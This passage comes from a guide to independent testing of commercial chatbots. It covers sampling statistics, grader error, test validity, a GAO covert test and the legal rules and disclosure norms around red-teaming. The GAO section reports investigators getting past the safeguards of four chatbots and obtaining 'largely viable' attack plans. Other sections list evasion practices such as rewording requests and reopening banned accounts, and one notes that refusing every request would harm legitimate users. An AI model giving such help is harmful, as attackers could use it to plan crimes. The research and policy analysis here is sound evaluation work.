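Repeating questions also makes the sample seem larger than it is. A team that writes 20 questions and asks each one 50 times has 1,000 replies but not 1,000 independent tests. If a question is easy for the product, all 50 replies may be fine, and the last 49 add almost nothing to what the team knows about other questions.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per question and ρ (rho) is how similar the results for the same question are. It ranges from 0 (no more alike than results for different questions) to 1 (always identical). Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 50 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 replies provide about as much information as 39 independent tests. The table applies this adjustment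 to an observed failure rate of 12%.

| Design | Replies | Effective tests if ρ = 0.5 | 95% interval for an observed 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 5 times each | 100 | 33 | 5% to 27% |
| 20 questions, 50 times each | 1,000 | 39 | 5% to 26% |
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 100 | 7% to 20% |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% to 14% |

Repeating each question 50 times instead of 5 takes ten times as many runs but adds little information. With 20 questions and this value of ρ, no number of repeats can give the team more than 40 effective tests. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether a question fails every time or only occasionally. After that, the team should put its remaining effort into new questions.

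ChatGPT Health's 52% error rate is especially uncertain because the 64 replies behind it came from only four cases. If the correlation between replies to the same case (ρ) were 0.5, the 64 replies would provide as much information as between seven and eight independent tests, and the confidence interval would run from roughly 22% to 80%. Clustering is a much smaller problem for the WashU study, which extracted 98,020 checkable claims from Google summaries and found that about 11% contradicted the cited sources or lacked support in them. Claims in the same summary are not independent, but there were roughly 7,600 summaries, with about 13 claims in each. Even with a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample would be about 14,000 claims.

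Researchers can estimate ρ from the results, or they can draw new samples of whole questions at random and see how much the rate changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI systems as peer reviewers, used the second approach to calculate its intervals. It resampled its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together.

### When the grader is wrong

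The calculations so far are for a grader that never makes a mistake. A grader's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it passes. Suppose an AI grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of a chatbot's replies. The true failure rate is then only about 3.5%.

The reason is that acceptable replies vastly outnumber failures. Of 1,000 replies, about 35 are real failures, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 965, which is 48. That makes 80 flagged replies, of which 60% are false alarms. To work backwards from the observed rate to the true one, researchers can use this formula:

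true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the observed rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, or sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate. The paper credits Rogan and Gladen, who published the formula in 1978. Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen a population for a rare disease.

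The correction requires a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that both people and the AI have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends including the calibration set's uncertainty in the final interval, which can make that interval much wider. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 comes from 100 acceptable replies, of which the grader wrongly flagged 5. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is then about 2% to 11%. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the observed flag rate of 8% implies a true rate between 6% and 7%. If it is above 8%, false alarms could account for every flag, and the formula gives a negative number. The team should then either enlarge the calibration set or have people read all the flagged replies.

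The correction formula also becomes unstable when the grader is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so any error in the numerator becomes five times as large. A calibration set must also contain enough real failures. The NYU trial run would not meet this requirement, since its graders judged every reply accurate.

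Comparing products is harder still, because a grader may judge one more accurately than another. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison can mislead even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, so the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which researchers found that automated graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

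Researchers who calibrate a grader on one model and use it for several assume that such differences don't exist. In the study of AI reviewers, the researchers made a similar assumption within a single task. They used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews were similar, and checked it against 164 pairs with known answers, which gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. They had to assume that these figures held for all 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

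### Does the test measure the harm it names?

Validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A study can lack validity even if it has thousands of independent questions and a nearly perfect grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise and easy to grade but would produce worthless results.

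Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study comparing 17 attack methods. The study used 160 requests in 16 categories that the big AI companies' policies restrict, such as adult content and political activities. Between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded in their plain form, depending on the model. The requests that succeeded were not necessarily harmful, since the set included one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, the study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a breach of an explicit OpenAI ban. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case. They found two others clearly harmless and the remaining seven borderline.

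A test that treats every refusal as safe and every answer as a failure would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. That chatbot would also turn away a survivor who asks how to find a tracker in a car, which could be more dangerous than answering. A valid test includes legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones and counts refusals of those as failures too.

A result can also be described as showing more than the test measured. In the WashU study, the cited pages contradicted or did not support 11% of the claims in Google's summaries. Some of those claims may be true but have the wrong citation. To show that 11% were false, the team would have had to check whether each claim was true, not only whether the cited pages supported it.

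### Compared with what?

Many findings also depend on a baseline, meaning what the user would have got without the product. Without the chatbot, a pregnant customer might have read the leaflet in the packet, which probably tells her to see a doctor. The chatbot omits that advice 12% of the time, so it makes her worse off than the leaflet would. If she would otherwise have asked an anonymous forum, the chatbot might be an improvement.

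The baseline matters most for dangerous information, because so much of it is already public. AI companies use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what other sources provide. Measuring it takes an experiment in which researchers would randomly divide people with similar skills into two groups and give both the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. One group would have only a search engine, and the other would also have the chatbot. Experts would then score the results without knowing which group produced them. This takes far longer than questioning a chatbot for an afternoon. The participants also need roughly the same skills as the attackers the researchers are worried about, since a chemist may gain nothing from advice that would greatly help a beginner.

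Some claims that a problem exists don't need a baseline. If a company promises that its chatbot will refer pregnant customers to a doctor and the chatbot doesn't, the company has broken its promise, regardless of what a web search would have produced.

### Products that no longer exist

After a developer withdraws the version that a team tested, other researchers can regrade the old replies if the team saved them. The WashU team saved each summary, its citations and the text of the cited pages, so others can recheck the 98,020 claims even after Google changes the feature or the websites change. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code. These problems are often impossible to correct later unless the researchers logged every attempt in detail.

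Repeating the test on the current version checks only whether the flaw is still there. A better result may mean that the developer fixed the flaw, but an unrelated update may have hidden it, the second test may have been easier, or the difference may be chance. If the medicines chatbot went from 12 failures in 100 to 7 in another 100, nobody could be confident that it had improved. Where the developer offers old and new versions through its API at the same time, researchers can rule out most of these explanations by putting the same questions to both in the same week and using the same grader. They should include some unpublished questions, in case the developer has trained the model on the published ones.

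### Who paid, and who works for whom

A conflict of interest can bias a study even if nobody fakes a result, because researchers make many small decisions about which product to test, when to stop and whether to publish a dull result. Funding from the developer is the obvious conflict, and free API credits are a milder one whose effect is hard to predict. A team that can test one company's models for free may test them more than others and so find more flaws in them, or it may hesitate to publish results that could lead the company to withdraw the credits. An author who works for a rival developer has a reason to look hard for flaws in the tested product, but less reason to publish the same flaws in their employer's product.

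Chouldechova and her five co-authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and is a major investor in OpenAI. They conclude that many published failure rates mean less than they seem to, which is a convenient conclusion for Microsoft, and one of the results they dispute concerned OpenAI's models. But readers can check the argument without trusting them, by calculating 0.99 to the power of 392 or comparing the ten political requests with the policy. Their conflict of interest would matter much more if the argument depended on data that only Microsoft could see.

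Developers also influence research by deciding which outsiders may examine their systems and on what terms. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A useful declaration of interests would therefore list grants, the value of any credits, the authors' recent employers and shareholdings, and any companies that saw a draft and could ask for changes. Declarations don't remove bias, but researchers can limit it by publishing the test plan beforehand and every reply afterwards.

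### A government test of four chatbots

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published test results that included both existence and rate claims. GAO worked much as academic red-teamers do, using ordinary accounts and not telling the developers. It also printed their replies, so readers can see what the developers disputed.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how commercially available AI could help somebody commit a serious crime. Investigators chose two scenarios with the help of experts: an attack intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They selected the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The report refers to the platforms only as A, B, C and D. According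 to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform.

All four platforms showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past the safeguards on all of them. In less than 12 hours, each had provided information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and called the plans "largely viable".

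GAO acknowledged limits to its results. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some output contained errors, including inaccurate maps. GAO judged whether the information could help with planning, and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded. It changed some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a malfunction, a typical limit of black-box access.

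The table lists the companies' four main objections and GAO's answers, as IBTimes UK and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) report them.

| Objection | Raised by | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| There were too few trials for statistical significance, and the platforms were not comparable | Anthropic | It agreed |
| There was no comparison with ordinary web searches | Anthropic | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope |
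| It was unclear which details came from the chatbot | OpenAI | The methodology gave more information, and ChatGPT did eventually provide information that could be used in an attack |
| The models were older ones | Google | The test covered the versions available at the time |

Anthropic's point about the number of trials is a valid objection to any claim about rates. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The platforms can't be ranked either, partly because two of them had a different task from the other two. But one success per platform is enough to show that each could fail in this way.

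An exchange about the prompts shows how the two kinds of claim get confused. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts. By his account, it classed a third of the replies as benign, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. The two statements are compatible, because the company was describing how often harmful replies occurred and Walsh was saying only that some did. A low failure rate per reply offers little protection if an attacker needs only a few bad replies and can keep asking.

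OpenAI's question about the origin of the details is the only one of the four objections that could defeat the existence claim, because if the investigators supplied the important parts of a plan, the chatbot didn't. OpenAI had good reason to ask, since MeriTalk reports that GAO assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and the investigators' own experience. GAO's answer doesn't fully settle the matter. A record tracing each detail to its source would, but GAO withheld its prompts for safety. OpenAI did identify three ChatGPT responses that fell short of its policies, which establishes a flaw but not that ChatGPT wrote a workable plan.

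If those three were among the 325 responses that OpenAI says it reviewed, the failure rate was just under 1%. But OpenAI graded each reply separately against its policies, whereas GAO assessed whether the replies were useful taken together. A conversation could be dangerous even if each reply were acceptable, so a company that grades replies one at a time may underestimate the problem.

Because the test used older models, its finding applies only to the period when they were current. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four companies say they have improved their safeguards since. The test therefore can't show what their products would do in November, and Walsh went beyond the evidence by telling reporters that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The companies' assurances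 are also weak evidence. OpenAI ran the old requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and which refused the prompts behind the three bad responses. That is encouraging, but GAO's investigators also met refusals at first and then changed their approach, which replaying a fixed list of prompts doesn't test. OpenAI also ran the replay itself. A proper retest would let outside investigators start afresh on the new model.

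Anthropic also wanted to reproduce the results. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for any further detail the agency could share, so that it could use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. ABC News says GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Outside researchers have only the published report, so they cannot check how much help each chatbot gave.

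The missing baseline most weakens GAO's public claim that chatbots save time. GAO wrote in its web summary that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". Yet GAO had told Anthropic that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope, and nobody timed a comparable investigator using a search engine. The claim may well be true, since chatbots are good at quickly combining scattered information, but this test provides no evidence of how much time they saved. Without a baseline, the test also can't show that chatbots have made attacks more likely, although Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, cited it in calling for legislation.

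SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. If so, the results for Grok may not apply to free users or users abroad. The objection is fair but limited, because an attacker can also buy a subscription.

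## Are researchers allowed to test commercial AI systems?

US law probably allows researchers to test a commercial chatbot by typing in questions and reading the replies. But the company may forbid the test in its contract, and it can close the tester's account without going to court. Other tests are much riskier. Breaking into someone else's account can violate computer-crime law, and getting an image generator to produce sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the tester's motive.

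### What the contract forbids

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service. Most AI companies also have a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Longpre and colleagues, whose 2024 paper proposed a safe harbor for testers, explain that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms, so the company can close the account or sue.

The pharmacist and colleagues in the invented example would probably have no trouble asking their 200 questions about medicines in pregnancy, because the chatbot is meant to answer such questions. If they also wanted to test whether it would help somebody poison a relative, they would have to ask for something the usage policy forbids. The contract therefore hinders tests of safeguards much more than tests of ordinary advice, although a harmless study can also break the terms if the researchers send their questions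 automatically and the company bans that.

According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection in March 2024 all prohibited much of the work researchers do to find weaknesses in safeguards. The companies' documents often welcomed independent research without saying when it would be allowed. Enforcement was uneven and OpenAI was often lax, but Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. The paper omits the details of most cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't check them.

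The paper does describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen twice after the first results came out. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property rights. Its terms included the warning "we're going to come find You" for anyone whose knowing infringement cost the company money.

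Southen did finish the project, but *MasterKey*, a study of several chatbots, had to be cut back. It left Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment and ran a smaller one on it instead, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated attempts to get past its safeguards led to account suspension. Another researcher, Boucher, reports a ban by an unnamed service for this kind of testing.

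### Is it hacking?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and it allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. A developer could argue that a researcher who uses a chatbot in a way the developer forbids has exceeded authorized access.

It has become harder to argue that breaking a website's terms of service violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that using permitted parts for a bad reason is not enough. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. A federal district court had ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate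 the Act. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed audit studies of online platforms, brought that case with other researchers. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in May 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge "good-faith security research". To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

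The policy helps someone who finds a way to read other customers' questions. It is less clear that it helps the pharmacist, since a chatbot that fails to refer pregnant customers in Tagalog doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

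Longpre and colleagues cite one sign that a developer might make the hacking argument. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue a university team, because OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, but it may still worry a university's lawyers.

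### Copyright and the exemption that failed

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had things like encrypted DVDs in mind, but software is copyrighted too, so security researchers have long worried about the rule. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

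In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters then asked for it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including research into discrimination and other harmful output. These supporters included HackerOne, a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the safe-harbor paper, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support (Cohen, *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*). The opponents included the organisations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the wording would let people unlock disc players.

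The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register wrote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But the Register concluded that an exemption would not help, because section 1201 probably didn't forbid the research. The table gives the reasoning for each practice that supporters described.

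| What researchers do | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban | The tester enters a valid password. Most district courts have held that this does not bypass a lock, even if the tester has no permission to use the password |
| Space out automated requests to stay under a usage limit | This complies with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
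| Word a request so that it gets past the safeguards | The safeguards do not work as a lock on the software. An almost endless variety of requests gets through, and the system processes this one like any other |
| Train the model further through the company's service, which can weaken its safeguards | Customers can weaken the safeguards this way by accident, so they are unlikely to count as an effective lock |

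The Register found that section 1201 does not cover opening new accounts after a ban, but added that this was not an approval of the practice. Hacking into an account would be different, because a password system is a typical example of a lock that the law protects.

The other reason for refusing was that section 1201 wasn't the cause of the researchers' difficulties. A company that dislikes a test can close the account, limit the number of questions or withdraw the model, and a copyright exemption would not stop it. The supporters' draft exemption covered testing "with the authorization" of the system's owner or operator, so it would not have helped testers who lacked permission, and those who had permission didn't need an exemption.

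The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises the Register on these exemptions, agreed with most of this. Its one disagreement was about getting a chatbot to reveal instructions that its developer has trained it to keep secret. NTIA thought that this did bypass a lock, and that researchers therefore needed an exemption. Its case is reasonable, because the tester obtains text that the company was deliberately withholding. A team that only studies a chatbot's replies would face less legal risk.

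NTIA also wanted to drop the requirement for the operator's permission. The Register had "significant reservations" about allowing testing on servers that the testers had no legal right to use, partly because somebody has to pay for the computing it uses. Heavy unauthorized testing might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services.

Campaigners took the decision fairly well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news", and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said it had reduced the legal risk but fell short of full protection. Their reading is sound, but the Register was interpreting the law on what the decision calls a thin record, and a court could disagree. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024),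 Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which was outside the scope of section 1201.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering a new round of exemptions. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until December 7 to file their evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. An exemption for AI research would face the same test as in 2024, so its supporters would need examples of projects that section 1201 itself had stopped.

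The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for good-faith security research as up for renewal. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption will probably continue until October 2030. It is of limited use for testing chatbots because researchers must have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's authorization. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to interpret the exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that a biased output might count as a security flaw, but the Register declined.

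### Images that are illegal to make

Testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is the clearest case in which good intentions may not protect a researcher. A team might reasonably want to run this test because offenders will try the same thing, but a successful test creates an illegal image. US federal law can treat realistic computer-generated images as child pornography, and it has no general exception for safety testing. Following the usual advice to save every output adds to the legal risk, because keeping the image is a separate offence from making it.

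A developer that permits testing can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise that the government won't prosecute. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal would protect testers only from civil claims. They recommend that governments publish clear rules for testing whether models produce illegal content and, where appropriate, create a safe harbor for such testing. They suggest that guaranteeing protection from prosecution might require a new statute, although the Justice Department could also issue a statement like its 2022 policy on security research.

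In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The legal protection covers only authorised testers, so a university team could not run such a test and claim good faith afterwards. A team without explicit legal authority in its own country should leave this test to others.

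### The safe-harbor proposal

For other kinds of testing, Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two voluntary promises. One, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

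The technical safe harbor is a promise not to close researchers' accounts, or at least to reopen them when a suspension was a mistake. Later that year, the Copyright Office strengthened the case for this half of the proposal when it found that account closures, rather than copyright law, obstructed researchers.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. If they came across personal data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. Most of these conditions come from existing practice in computer security. Under the paper's proposal, the company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their safe harbors, which would have let them withdraw protection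 from a researcher whose findings they disliked.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did rather than who they were, and that researchers would have to justify their actions afterwards. Anyone who used a chatbot's answers to commit fraud, or who ignored the disclosure rules, would get no protection.

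This works well for lawsuits, because by the time a company sues, it can find out what the person did with the AI's answers. It works less well for account suspensions. A company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to block someone who asks how to attack an electrical grid, and a careful tester's messages may look exactly like an attacker's. GAO's investigators, for example, deliberately acted like people planning an attack. If the company waits, it may give a real attacker information that it can't take back by closing the account later.

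The paper acknowledges that telling the two apart is the main difficulty and proposes two ways to handle it. Under the first, universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own keys to the company's programming interface, so the company could trace misuse back to it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Under the second, the company would still suspend accounts as it saw fit, but researchers could appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent reviewers.

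Approval in advance could shut out people without connections, such as Southen, if companies accepted only a few partners. It also tells the company which accounts belong to testers, so the company could treat them differently from ordinary customers, by accident or on purpose. A team measuring what customers experience would also need some unmarked accounts. Appeals avoid this problem, but a reinstatement that takes two months is little use to a team studying a product that changes every few weeks. For most studies of public apps, a fast appeals process still seems better, because it lets the team test as an ordinary customer.

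### How much research do the rules prevent?

The case for a safe harbor depends partly on how much good research the present rules discourage, and the evidence on this is thin. Longpre and colleagues relied mainly on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They report that researchers delayed projects, waited for others to go first, or chose milder subjects. Some studied text when images might have mattered more. Others shared results only with a few close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish.

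The paper calls this an "imperfect sample" because it includes only people who had decided to do safety research. It leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the participants were campaigning to change the rules, and they may have remembered the obstacles better than the projects that went smoothly. Informal discussions can't show which bias is larger.

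The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argued that the large number of signatures on an open letter calling for a safe harbor showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". But people can sign out of sympathy, without having dropped a project of their own.

The U.S. Copyright Office was not persuaded by these arguments. It pointed to many published studies of commercial chatbots that reported no trouble, including *MasterKey*, which tested products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It also noted that the safe-harbor paper gave no example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. The paper said that replacing suspended accounts could cost hundreds of dollars, and the Register asked how that compared with a normal research budget.

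These are fair criticisms of the claim about section 1201, the only one the Register had to decide. They apply less to the effect of contracts and account closures, because abandoned studies are unlikely to be published. The Register also accepted that both *MasterKey* and the Midjourney case provided some evidence that account restrictions hinder researchers. NTIA looked at the same record and gave more weight to the academics' statements.

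Researchers could abandon work on AI products, as some have on social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. This is better evidence than a petition because it concerns people who say they stopped. A similar survey about AI would ask university researchers which tests they had planned, which they had dropped or changed, and whether the reason was a lawyer, an ethics board, a lost account or something unrelated, such as money. It is reasonable to believe that the rules discourage some research, particularly on safeguards, but nobody can say how much without such a survey.

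### What the companies have promised

OpenAI responded first. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought the scope remained ambiguous. On its page about reporting security problems, OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities. The detailed rules are on the page for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. A researcher needs to read those rules before starting, because the general invitation doesn't settle which tests are allowed.

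Under its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in early 2026, Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. Those terms suit a security specialist, who can stop after one successful break-in, but not a team that has to ask hundreds of questions to measure a failure rate.

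Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans getting around its safety filters but says the company may make exceptions for scientific and educational purposes, among others. Researchers can cite this exception clause in an appeal, but it is weaker than a safe harbor because Google decides whether to make the exception.

Companies also run researcher access programmes, which may provide free credits or deeper access to a model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has one for work on safety and misuse, separate from its network of paid testers. These programmes can make a study cheaper, and sometimes make it possible, but they protect only the people the company selects. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that it helped to know somebody at the company, and that applicants without connections might never get a reply. A safe harbor would protect anyone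 who followed its rules, including people whose research the company would not have chosen to support.

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties make claims against them. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement contains no equivalent of the technical half, such as a promise to restore suspended accounts.

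The text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and many AI products involve more than one company. If the business behind the medicines chatbot adopted the text but rented its model from OpenAI, the promise would bind the business but not OpenAI. The pharmacist's team might be safe from a lawsuit by the chatbot business but still break OpenAI's usage policy with its questions.

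HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so a research team can check the profile of the company it wants to test.

The European Union has gone further than individual companies' voluntary statements. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models, commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results.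 The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure.

This includes both protections Longpre and colleagues asked for, since "technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. But the promise covers evaluators who have received access under the code. The company sets the criteria for choosing them, so a team that simply buys four subscriptions can't assume it qualifies.

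### The new state laws

US states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers, and could have used this legislation to protect testers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of them had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None creates an offence for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

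That finding from Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, is about people who use an AI model as a tool to test something else, such as a hospital network they have permission to attack. Academic red-teamers such as the pharmacist's team test the AI product itself. A law could protect one group without protecting the other.

The review's main concern is an indirect effect of the bills, which it describes as an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to check first whether the person has permission. Ordinary security tests fall far below the bills' thresholds for disasters, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But a company has to act before a disaster happens, so it will probably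 restrict its AI's abilities that might lead to one. AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it is hard to know how much difference the laws will make.

Academic red-teamers could face the same pressure, because filters that block a security professional may also block, or report, a university team checking whether the filters work. Connecticut has partly addressed the problem for security professionals by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond what was authorized, so an authorized test of a hospital's network does not count as one. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but notes that developers can still treat such a test as misuse and block it.

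## Whom should researchers tell, and when should they publish?

A university team that finds a flaw in a chatbot has to decide whom to warn, how long to wait before publishing and how much detail to include. Most teams follow the example of software security, where researchers usually warn the developer privately and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

### How software security arrived at 90 days

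Locksmiths were already arguing in the 19th century about whether to reveal weaknesses in locks to the public or keep them within the trade. In software, supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish everything about a flaw as early as possible, because criminals may already know about it and customers can't demand a fix for something they haven't heard of. Opponents reply that most customers can do nothing until the company has a fix, and that publishing a flaw lets unskilled criminals attempt attacks they couldn't have devised themselves.

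Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and at first it favoured the companies because they decided how long they needed to fix a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had worked on those terms for over a decade. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

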